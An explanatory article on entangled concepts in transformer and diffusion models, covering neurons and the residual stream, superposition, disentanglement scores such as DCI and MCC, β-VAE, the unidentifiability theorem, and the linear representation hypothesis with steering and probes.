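# Entangled concepts in diffusion and transformer models, and methods for separating them

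## Neurons, activations and concepts in transformers and diffusion models

Large language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which generate images, are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from data. A trained model represents many concepts, which are properties of the input or output that a person could name, such as "past tense" or "wearing glasses". Nobody assigns these concepts to particular parts of the network, and people who look for one often find it spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts. Such concepts are called entangled. The field that studies these internals is mechanistic interpretability.

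Removing one concept from a language model can also damage others. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on texts sorted into classes, such as business, sports and science news. They ranked the neurons in each model's hidden layers by how strongly they responded to a class, then blanked out the top of the list. The models got worse at the target class, as intended, but also at the other classes, with all three ranking methods tested. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. Two random lists of that length would overlap by about 30%. Some of the extra overlap is unsurprising, because positive and negative film reviews have a lot in common.

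Image generators have a similar problem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes attempts to remove the concept of a horse from one. A method called ESD stopped the generator from drawing a horse when the prompt named one, but it still drew horses when the prompt mentioned only the surroundings in which they usually appear. A method that prevented this also degraded the generator's images of donkeys and zebras.

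### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2). It first looks up a list of numbers for each token in the text, with 768 numbers per token in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer then produces a new list for each token, and this list is called an activation vector.

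A layer updates the vectors in two moves. An attention block combines information from several tokens and adds its result to each token's vector. Then an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately and adds its own result. If *r* is a token's vector before the layer, the vector after it is

*r* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* that of the MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the sum with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

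Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons do this by reading a vector and writing its negative. This persistence is useful for experimenters, because a vector they add at one layer travels on to all the later ones (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Those layers are not linear, so doubling the added vector need not double its effect.

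Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has several heads that run in parallel. From each token's position in the stream, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, and the values contain the information it moves. The head scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. This average is multiplied by an output matrix and added to the receiving token's stream.

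The MLP is where the neurons are. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output in a form that makes each neuron's part visible (constant terms left out):

*m* = f(*x*·*k*₁) *v*₁ + f(*x*·*k*₂) *v*₂ + …

Here *x* is the vector that the block reads from the stream. Neuron *i* has an input vector *k*ᵢ and an output vector *v*ᵢ, both fixed once training ends. The neuron multiplies *x* with *k*ᵢ number by number and sums the products, which gives a single number. It passes that number through a simple curve f, and the result is its activation. A common choice of f is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Then the neuron adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the activation. It can add more or less of *v*ᵢ, but never anything else. (Newer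 models such as Llama 3 compute the activation as a product of two such readings, and the rest stays the same.)

A neuron's output vector is in the same space as the residual stream, so it can be compared with the vocabulary to see which tokens it makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi"; another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for such patterns in 120 randomly chosen GPT-2 output vectors. The students could fit only 37% of the top-scoring tokens to a concept, though this was more than the 16% for random vectors. The summed output of a whole MLP block was much harder to interpret. Only 12% of its top tokens fitted a concept, excluding function words and punctuation.

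The proportions matter too. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions: 3,072 against 768 in the smallest GPT-2, and there are twelve such blocks. Elhage and colleagues work out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one. They cannot all have a dimension to themselves, which is one reason to suspect superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. (A feature is a variable that the model itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it.)

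### Inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise a little at a time. To train one, developers take an image *x*₀ and blend it with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε

As the timestep *t* grows, *a*ₜ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero, so almost none of the image is left at high timesteps. The network receives *x*ₜ, *t* and a caption, and training adjusts its weights to bring its estimate of ε closer to the noise that was added. Many newer models estimate a quantity closely related to ε instead, but the difference matters little here.

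Generation reverses the process of adding noise. The program starts with pure noise at the highest timestep, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this, often for a few dozen steps. The image's broad layout tends to settle early and its fine texture late, so the effect of an edit can depend on when it is made. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image and convert it to pixels only at the end.

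For years the usual denoising network was a U-Net. It shrinks the image in stages to a coarse grid and then expands it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Many newer systems use a transformer instead, with small patches of the image as its tokens. Both kinds of network have an activation vector for each position in the image at each layer and timestep, and a concept may be represented differently across positions, layers and timesteps.

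A text encoder, which is a separate transformer, turns the prompt into one vector per token. The denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention, which works like the attention described above except that the queries come from places in the image and the keys and values come from the prompt. Where a horse is forming, the token "horse" can get a high weight, and information from its value vector is then added to the activation vector at that place. Some diffusion transformers instead put prompt and image tokens into one sequence and run ordinary attention over all of them. An edit that only breaks the link from the word "horse" leaves intact the parts of the network that draw horses, which would fit the leakage that *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports.

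A common technique in concept editing runs the network twice per generation step, once with the prompt to get a noise estimate *e*₁ and once without it to get *e*₀. The difference *e*₁ − *e*₀ roughly measures what the prompt contributed. The program then uses *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀), with *w* above one, to exaggerate that contribution.

### Directions and readouts

A concept may be represented by a fixed combination of entries in an activation vector, even if no single entry represents it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes features this way, as directions in activation space. An earlier example is the "gender" direction found in word vectors. A direction is itself a vector, and its dot product with an activation vector measures how strongly the direction is present. The dot product is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding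 up the results. An MLP neuron performs the same operation with its input vector.

Take a model with only three numbers per token, and suppose that it uses these directions, each of length one:

- past tense: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- plural: (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- question: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose a token's activation vector is (1, 2, 1). The past-tense readout is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2.2. An experimenter can change the vector by adding three units of the past-tense direction, which gives (2.8, 4.4, 1), or by setting the second number, which has the largest weight in the readout, to zero, which gives (1, 0, 1).

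| Readout | Original | Past-tense direction added | Second number blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Plural | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Question | 2.0 | 3.44 | 0.8 |

Setting a single number to zero affects all three concepts, because all three directions use it. Adding three units of the past-tense direction leaves "plural" unchanged, because the two directions are at right angles and their dot product is zero. It also increases "question" by 1.44 units, because the past-tense and question directions have a dot product of 0.48.

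### Why a neuron's axis is special

Whether it makes sense to study activations one number at a time depends on where in the network they come from. Suppose someone rotates the whole residual stream, and rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. Every activation vector becomes a different list of numbers, but all the dot products stay the same and the model behaves exactly as before. The individual coordinates therefore cannot have meant anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning no preferred axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) uses this freedom to rotate the stream of a trained model until its least useful directions line up with coordinates, and then deletes those coordinates. Removing a tenth of the stream of the language model Mistral 7B raised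 its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.49 to 6.47.

Inside the MLP, however, rotating the activations can change the result, because the function f acts on each number separately. For example, a ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, training may align features with neurons. This isn't guaranteed, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

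In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that preserves subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B when all other units are held at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, even though the output is just a weighted sum of the activations. They suspect the activation function's curve causes this difference.

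The transformer architecture treats all axes of the residual stream alike, but training can make some of them different. In large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if all axes are alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a small model. They then rotated a whole model at random, and its loss hardly changed, so the model did not need those axes to work. They mainly suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model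 as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

In the masking experiment with the news classes, Haider and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of a layer's output vector, not units inside an MLP. One would expect such coordinates to be mixed, and a coordinate that is very large on every input could rank near the top of every class's list. Their result shows how badly blanking coordinates works, but it is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

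The rotation argument applies only partly to image generators. A U-Net's convolutional blocks usually apply a nonlinear function directly to each coordinate of the residual stream, so the coordinates do have a special status. Many diffusion transformers multiply each coordinate by a factor that depends on the timestep, which also makes the computation depend somewhat on the choice of axes.

### Inspection and control

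People want to separate concepts so that they can inspect what a model is representing at a given moment, and so that they can control the model by changing one thing and nothing else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists both among the aims of mechanistic interpretability, as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and modifying the mechanisms inside them.

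*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) puts the ideal of control into a formula for the case of removing a concept *c*. If the original model M assigns a concept to each input, the edited model M′ should satisfy

M′(*x*) ≠ M(*x*) when M(*x*) = *c*, and M′(*x*) = M(*x*) otherwise.

That standard is clear for a model that gives each input one label. But a picture of a horse in a field has many concepts, and the formula does not cover the field and the light, which someone removing the horse presumably wants to keep. An edit can change activations while the model runs, or change the weights permanently. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the weights by breaking MLP vectors into finer components, deleting those that belong to a concept such as Harry Potter, and putting the vectors back together.

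Being able to read a concept from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to control it. In the three-number example, the past-tense readout is perfectly accurate, but changing the activations along its direction also changes "question". A concept can also be easy to read from activations that the model makes little use of. When Thrash and colleagues changed the stream by a fixed amount in different directions, some directions altered the output far more than others. Tests that intervene on the model are meant to detect this, but mixed neurons make their results harder to interpret. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a neuron that serves several concepts confounds their causal pathways, so an experimenter who changes it cannot easily tell which concept caused the effect.

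Researchers can also control a model's behavior without fully inspecting the model. For example, they have found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding that this direction fully accounts for refusal, since undiscovered structures in the model may also contribute.

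## What counts as entangled and what counts as disentangled

People who call two concepts entangled may mean any of four things:

- One neuron responds to both concepts.
- The directions of the two concepts overlap, so that their dot product is not zero.
- The concepts are correlated in the data, so that inputs with one have the other unusually often or unusually rarely.
- Changing one concept in the model changes the other.

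These often occur together, but each can also occur alone. For example, suppose a tiny model represents two concepts, A and B, with strengths *a* and *b* on a given input. Two neurons compute their activations from *a* and *b* (with no activation function, for simplicity), and each adds its output vector, scaled by its activation, to a two-dimensional stream. Later layers recover A and B by taking the dot product of the stream with a readout vector for each concept. A concept's direction is the change in the stream when the concept's strength rises by one.

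| The only entanglement | Activations of the two neurons | Directions of A and B | Readout vectors for A and B | *a* and *b* in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed neurons | 0.71(*a* − *b*) and 0.71(*a* + *b*) | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | same as the directions | independent |
| Overlapping directions | *a* and *b* | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) | independent |
| Correlated data | *a* and *b* | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | same as the directions | correlated |
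| Side effects | *a* and *b* | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) | independent |

In the row with overlapping directions, the directions have a dot product of 0.6, yet adding a unit of A leaves the reading of B unchanged. The readout vectors compensate for the overlap, since B's readout vector, (0, 1.25), has a dot product of zero with A's direction, (1, 0). In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a concept's reading is its own signal plus, for every other concept, that other concept's strength times the dot product of its direction with the first concept's readout vector. Interference therefore depends on how a concept's readout vector lines up with other concepts' directions, not only on how the directions line up with each other. Full compensation is impossible once there are more concepts than dimensions, because some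 directions are then weighted sums of others.

Even the angle between two directions is partly a matter of convention. Multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the next layer's weights can change the angles without changing the output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this to a small classifier of handwritten digits. All its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of two images' activation vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length one) changed by 0.13 on average. Transformers allow fewer such changes, because most rescale each vector by its length before a layer uses it, and that step is compatible with rotations but not arbitrary stretching.

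Correlated data can make a neuron that responds to one concept look as if it responds to several. If the older people in a set of portraits wear glasses more often, a neuron that responds only to glasses will also be active more often for older people. Finding out which concept it responds to requires portraits of young people with glasses and old people without them. If two concepts always occur together in the data, there are no such examples.

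Side effects can arise after the layer that someone is looking at. In the last row of the table, a later layer uses A when it computes B, so adding one unit of A raises the reading of B by 0.5. Something like this happens in language models: Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found units that each tracked a single concept but changed several concepts in the output when turned up. (The units came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activation vectors into a few directions.)

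### A rotation that mixes neurons and loses nothing

The mixed neurons in the table are what one gets by rotating a clean code by 45 degrees. Take an input with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The clean code is (3, 1). The rotated code is

((3 − 1)/√2, (3 + 1)/√2) = (1.41, 2.83).

Each neuron now depends on both concepts, but both strengths are easy to recover. The sum of the two activations, divided by √2, is 3, and the second minus the first, divided by √2, is 1. The two directions are still perpendicular, so adding to A along its direction leaves B unchanged. Setting either neuron to zero, however, would change the strength of both concepts.

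Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that mixed neurons don't prove superposition, since a rotated code can have mixed neurons without storing more features than dimensions. The rotation preserves all the information only if the activation function is left out, because a ReLU would set the first neuron's activation to zero whenever *b* is larger than *a*.

### Scores for disentanglement

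*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, now known together as DCI. Computing them requires data with labels for *K* concepts and a representation with *L* neurons (or other units). One trains a probe, a simple predictor, to predict each concept from the neurons, and measures how much it relies on each neuron. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the importance of neuron *i* for predicting concept *j*, scaled so that the importances for each concept sum to one.

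For disentanglement, one looks at a single neuron and asks how its importance divides among the concepts. With *P*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢⱼ / (*R*ᵢ₁ + … + *R*ᵢₖ), where the sum runs over all *K* concepts, the neuron's score is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ

with logarithms to base *K*, and 0 log 0 counted as zero. The score is 1 if the neuron matters for one concept only, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score *D* is an average in which more important neurons have more weight.

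Completeness looks at a single concept and asks how many neurons it takes to predict it:

*C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ

with logarithms to base *L*. The overall *C* is the plain average over concepts. Informativeness is one minus the probe's average error.

Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), needs no probe. For each concept, one finds the neuron whose activation correlates with it most strongly, and then averages those correlations:

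MCC = (1/*K*) Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(*n*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)|

where *n*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *z*ⱼ the value of concept *j*.

In the clean two-neuron code, each neuron has importance 1 for one concept and 0 for the other, so *D*ᵢ = 1 + 1 × log₂ 1 = 1 for both, and *D* = 1. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the probe gives the two neurons weights of equal size for each concept, so every importance is one half. Each neuron then scores

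*D*ᵢ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0,

and *D* = 0. The following table adds two other codes, assuming that the concepts are independent and vary equally. Informativeness is 1 in every row.

| Code | *D* | *C* | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Three neurons, two of them copies of A | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

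A rotation of only 10 degrees costs more than half of the disentanglement score and almost none of the MCC, so a high MCC is compatible with a good deal of mixing. Correlated data can inflate the MCC too. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, a single neuron that represents A perfectly gives an MCC of 0.95, even if the model does not represent B at all. (Some versions of the score forbid using one neuron for two concepts.)

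DCI scores depend on the probe. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) computed them for the raw pixels of robot-arm photographs labelled with seven properties, such as the color of the object the arm holds. The pixels scored 0.22 for disentanglement with a small neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest (a large set of decision trees).

Another score, explicitness, is high if a very simple probe does as well as a complex one. The rotated code gets a perfect 1 because a linear probe decodes it without error. Across 30 image representations, explicitness had a 0.96 correlation with how well linear probes did on new tasks, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. Mixed neurons are thus a small obstacle for someone who has labels and only wants to read concepts, but they matter more to someone who inspects or edits neurons one at a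 time.

None of these scores measures side effects. In the made-up model, the neurons in the side-effects row score 1 on everything.

### β-VAE and the search for a definition

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on small image models, in which the aim was to train a network whose code is clean from the start. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, often ten numbers, and then reconstructs the image from it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder works from a random draw. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed the training objective by adding a single factor, β. Training maximizes

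E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image *x* from the code *z*. The second penalizes the distance between the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*(*z*|*x*), and a fixed distribution *p*(*z*) in which the entries of *z* are independent. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty for storing information in the code, and according to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) this encourages codes whose entries vary independently.

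β-VAE did improve disentanglement in the robot-arm comparison by Eastwood and colleagues. With neural-network probes, its disentanglement score was 0.46, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary VAE, though this is still far from the maximum of 1. Its informativeness was only slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

Disentanglement had no exact definition when Higgins, Amos and colleagues at DeepMind attempted one in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They based their definition on changes to the world rather than on a list of its properties. For example, an object on a grid might move horizontally, move vertically or change color, and each kind of change affects one property and leaves the other two alone. A representation is disentangled with respect to these changes if its space splits into a separate subspace for each kind of change, so that moving the object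 horizontally affects only the "horizontal" subspace, and likewise for the other two.

By this definition the 45-degree code is disentangled, because the subspaces need not line up with the axes, but its DCI disentanglement score is 0. People differ on whether each neuron should represent only one concept, and the two standards reflect that difference. The definition also allows a concept's subspace to have several dimensions, whereas the DCI completeness score drops when a concept takes up more than one neuron.

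The definition rules out some separations that seem natural, such as giving an object's rotations around the x, y and z axes separate subspaces. A quarter turn around x followed by one around y leaves the object in a different orientation than the same turns in the opposite order, so the three rotations are not independent changes and have to share a subspace.

The definition also requires choosing which changes count as basic. Higgins and colleagues note that the same set of changes can sometimes be divided in a way that mixes color with position, and they leave finding the natural division to future work.

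### Why data alone cannot settle the question

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem cannot be solved from unlabelled data alone.

1. Some process creates each image by drawing two or more independent factors *z*, such as size and brightness, and making an image from them.
2. The learner sees only the images.
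3. A code is disentangled if a change in one factor changes one entry of the code.
4. For any such factors, there is a reversible scrambling *f* such that the scrambled factors *f*(*z*) have exactly the same distribution as *z*, although each of them depends on all the original factors.
5. A second process could therefore draw the scrambled factors, unscramble them and make the image as before. It would produce the same images equally often.

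Images alone don't show which of the two processes produced them, so a learning method trained only on images must treat both processes the same way. If its code is disentangled with respect to the original factors, it is entangled with respect to the scrambled ones.

Premise 4 is surprising, and its proof uses a rotation. If two factors are independent and follow the standard bell curve, their joint distribution is a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree turn. For other distributions, the proof replaces each factor with its percentile, converts the percentiles into bell-curve values, rotates those, and converts back. For example, a grey square at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has bell-curve values of 1 and 0. Rotation turns them into 0.71 and 0.71, which puts the square at the 76th percentile on both scrambled factors. Shrinking the square to median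 size without changing its brightness moves both to the 50th. Almost any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many scrambled versions.

Size and brightness may well be the real factors, but people know this from experience with objects and lamps, and the distribution of the images does not contain that information. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs a built-in preference for some codes over others, and that the preference has to suit the data. They do not conclude that learning disentangled codes is hopeless in practice. β-VAE has such a preference because its encoder adds noise to each entry of the code separately, which gives the axes a special status, but those axes may not match the concepts that people care about.

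"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested how well the preferences built into disentanglement methods work. The study covered more than 12,000 trained models, using six methods (β-VAE and five relatives), seven image collections, six settings per method and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a model with a bad setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

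They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. When they took the setting that had scored best on one image collection and used it on another, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model in 59% of trials, little better than chance. They did not find that models with higher scores needed fewer examples to learn new tasks, but few of the models were well disentangled, so this is weak evidence about what a truly clean code would offer.

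### Assumptions that escape the theorem

Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, up to differences that do not matter, such as their order or units. Eastwood and colleagues relate identifiability to the scores. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, and the code has as many entries as there are factors, then each entry is a rescaled version of one factor, provided that the importance measure is zero only for entries that the probe ignores. Perfect informativeness and explicitness guarantee only that the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map, which could be a rotation.

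Labels are the simplest way to distinguish the original factors from scrambled ones. If someone has recorded the size of each square, the original factor matches the record and the scrambled one does not. But labels help identify only the concepts that people thought to label, and they cannot separate two concepts that always occur together.

**Paired examples** need less work. Suppose the learner gets pairs of images that differ in one factor, without being told which. The difference between the two images has one non-zero entry in the clean code, for example (1, 0), but two in the rotated code, (0.71, 0.71). A method that selects for sparse differences will therefore reject the rotated code. This works only if the pairs differ in one factor, or at most a few.

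**Interventions** are similar, except that the learner knows or controls what changed. Higgins and colleagues expect that an agent could discover the natural factors by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that their kind of disentanglement cannot be learned without such interaction. Researchers who study a trained network can test for side effects directly, by changing its activations as often as they like and measuring the effect on the output.

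**Sparsity** is the assumption that each factor is at or near zero on most inputs. The theorem still applies under this assumption alone, because the scrambled factors have the same distribution as the originals and are therefore just as sparse. Sparsity helps if we also assume that the code is a linear mixture of the factors, which rules out the transformation through percentiles and leaves only operations such as rotation. Suppose A and B are rarely active together, so typical clean codes are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Rotated by 45 degrees, they become (2.12, 2.12) and (−0.71, 0.71), which contain no zeros, so a search for the sparsest code would undo the rotation. This is a special case of an older result cited by Locatello and colleagues, that linear mixtures of independent factors can be separated if the factors do not follow the bell curve.

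Mueller and colleagues list other assumptions that researchers have used, including data from several environments, time-series data, and limits on how the decoder may combine factors. Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity and linear mixing, but Mueller and colleagues note that the usual designs have not been proven to identify the true factors. There is such a proof for a variant trained on the differences between paired inputs.

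## Concepts as directions in activation space

Sparse autoencoders assume linear mixing because many researchers think that language models themselves mix concepts this way. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, an activation vector *x* is approximately a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

*x* ≈ *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

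Here *d*ᵢ is the fixed direction of concept *i*, *s*ᵢ is the concept's strength on this input, and *b* is a vector that is the same for every input.

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates two claims in this formula. **Composition as addition** means that when several concepts are present, the model adds their vectors. For example, the vector for feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. **Intensity as scaling** means that a stronger or more certain concept has a longer vector in the same direction. If a text is only probably about Monday, its Monday vector should be shorter.

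Neither claim guarantees that a later layer can recover the strengths with dot products. A model could add up its concept vectors and still pack them so tightly that only a nonlinear procedure can separate them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore treat "linear accessibility" as a separate claim.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) also distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all concepts that way. A single counterexample would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Someone who wants to monitor or edit a model needs an intermediate claim to be true, that a concept nobody has tested yet will probably also behave like a direction.

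### Evidence from analogies, probes and steering

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation*, Victor Veitch called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and pointed out that people use "linear representation" in at least three senses. Word analogies, probes and steering each test a different sense.

The analogies come from models that assign one vector to each word. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". This works if the step from male to female is about the same vector for royalty as for ordinary people, as composition by addition predicts. The example somewhat overstates how well the arithmetic works, because the usual test excludes the three input words as answers, and without that rule the nearest word is often "king" itself.

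Linear probes can read many concepts, including quantities, from the activations of language models. For example, a probe can estimate the year in which a song, film or book came out from the activation vector at the end of its title. This shows that the information is linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a concept's direction. A common method is to average the activation vectors for inputs with the concept, do the same for inputs without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The experimenter then adds a multiple of this difference-of-means vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers have steered truthfulness, refusal and sentiment this way, but this fails for some behaviors. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activations of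 the two groups are well separated, and suggests that the unreliable behaviors have no coherent direction. A failed steering vector may instead be a bad estimate of a direction that does exist. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other concepts that happen to occur alongside the target.

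### Which dot product?

The directions of independent concepts often aren't at right angles, though one might expect them to be. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of course notes, contrasts two explanations. One is superposition, meaning that there may be too many concepts for all of them to have perpendicular directions. The other is that the ordinary dot product is the wrong way to measure the angle.

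Park, Choe and Veitch developed the second explanation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are a pair for gender, and "king" and the French "roi" are one for language. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other. Gender and language are, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

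A transformer scores each word by the dot product of the word's stored vector with the final activation vector, or context vector. As in Cain's digit classifier, an invertible matrix can change the angles between word vectors without changing the scores. The angle between two differences between word vectors therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses an inner product, a generalization of the dot product.

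Park and colleagues choose one in which causally separable concepts come out perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product, and estimate it as

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ *v*

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. This is the same as stretching the cloud of word vectors until it is equally wide in every direction and then taking ordinary dot products. (The stretching is called whitening.) The formula relies on the assumption that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary.

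Suppose a model has only four words, with these vectors:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (0, 0) | roi (0.6, 0.8) |
| Female | queen (1, 0) | reine (1.6, 0.8) |

The step from male to female is (1, 0), and the step from English to French is (0.6, 0.8). Their ordinary dot product is 0.6, so the concepts look related. Multiplying the language step by *C*⁻¹ gives (0, 5), whose dot product with the male-to-female step is zero.

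If (0, 5) is added to the context vector, "roi" gains 4 points on "king", while "queen" gains nothing on "king". Adding (0.6, 0.8) instead would also promote French, but "queen" would gain 0.6 points on "king". The causal inner product thus connects probes to steering vectors. The difference between two word vectors works as a probe, and multiplying it by *C*⁻¹ turns it into a steering vector.

However, perpendicular directions are weak evidence that concepts are separate. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on LessWrong, reports that the right angles found by Park and colleagues appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This is unsurprising because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Park and colleagues' derivation also depends on a simple link between context vectors and words,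 which exists at the end of the model but not in the middle layers.

### Circles and curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which fits them better than a single line, where Sunday would be far from Monday. They found the same for the months. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, grouped latents with similar directions, and looked at what each group contributed to the activation vectors.

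A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds a seventh of a turn, "three days later" is always the same rotation, so going from Saturday to Tuesday needs no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems of this kind and moved the activation vector along the circle. The answers changed as predicted, which is good evidence that the models use the circle to compute their answers.

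One could describe any circle with two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position, and call these two separate features. Engels and colleagues rule this out with a definition. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle do neither, since knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical ones. (A later section explains why a compressed code favors such a circle.)

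Circles contradict the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature is one-dimensional. But Olah argues that addition and scaling are the important part, and a circle can satisfy both. A model can add a point on the circle to the vectors of other concepts, and it can represent a less certain "Monday" with a point closer to the center. By this account, circles would require little change to most interpretability methods, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board".

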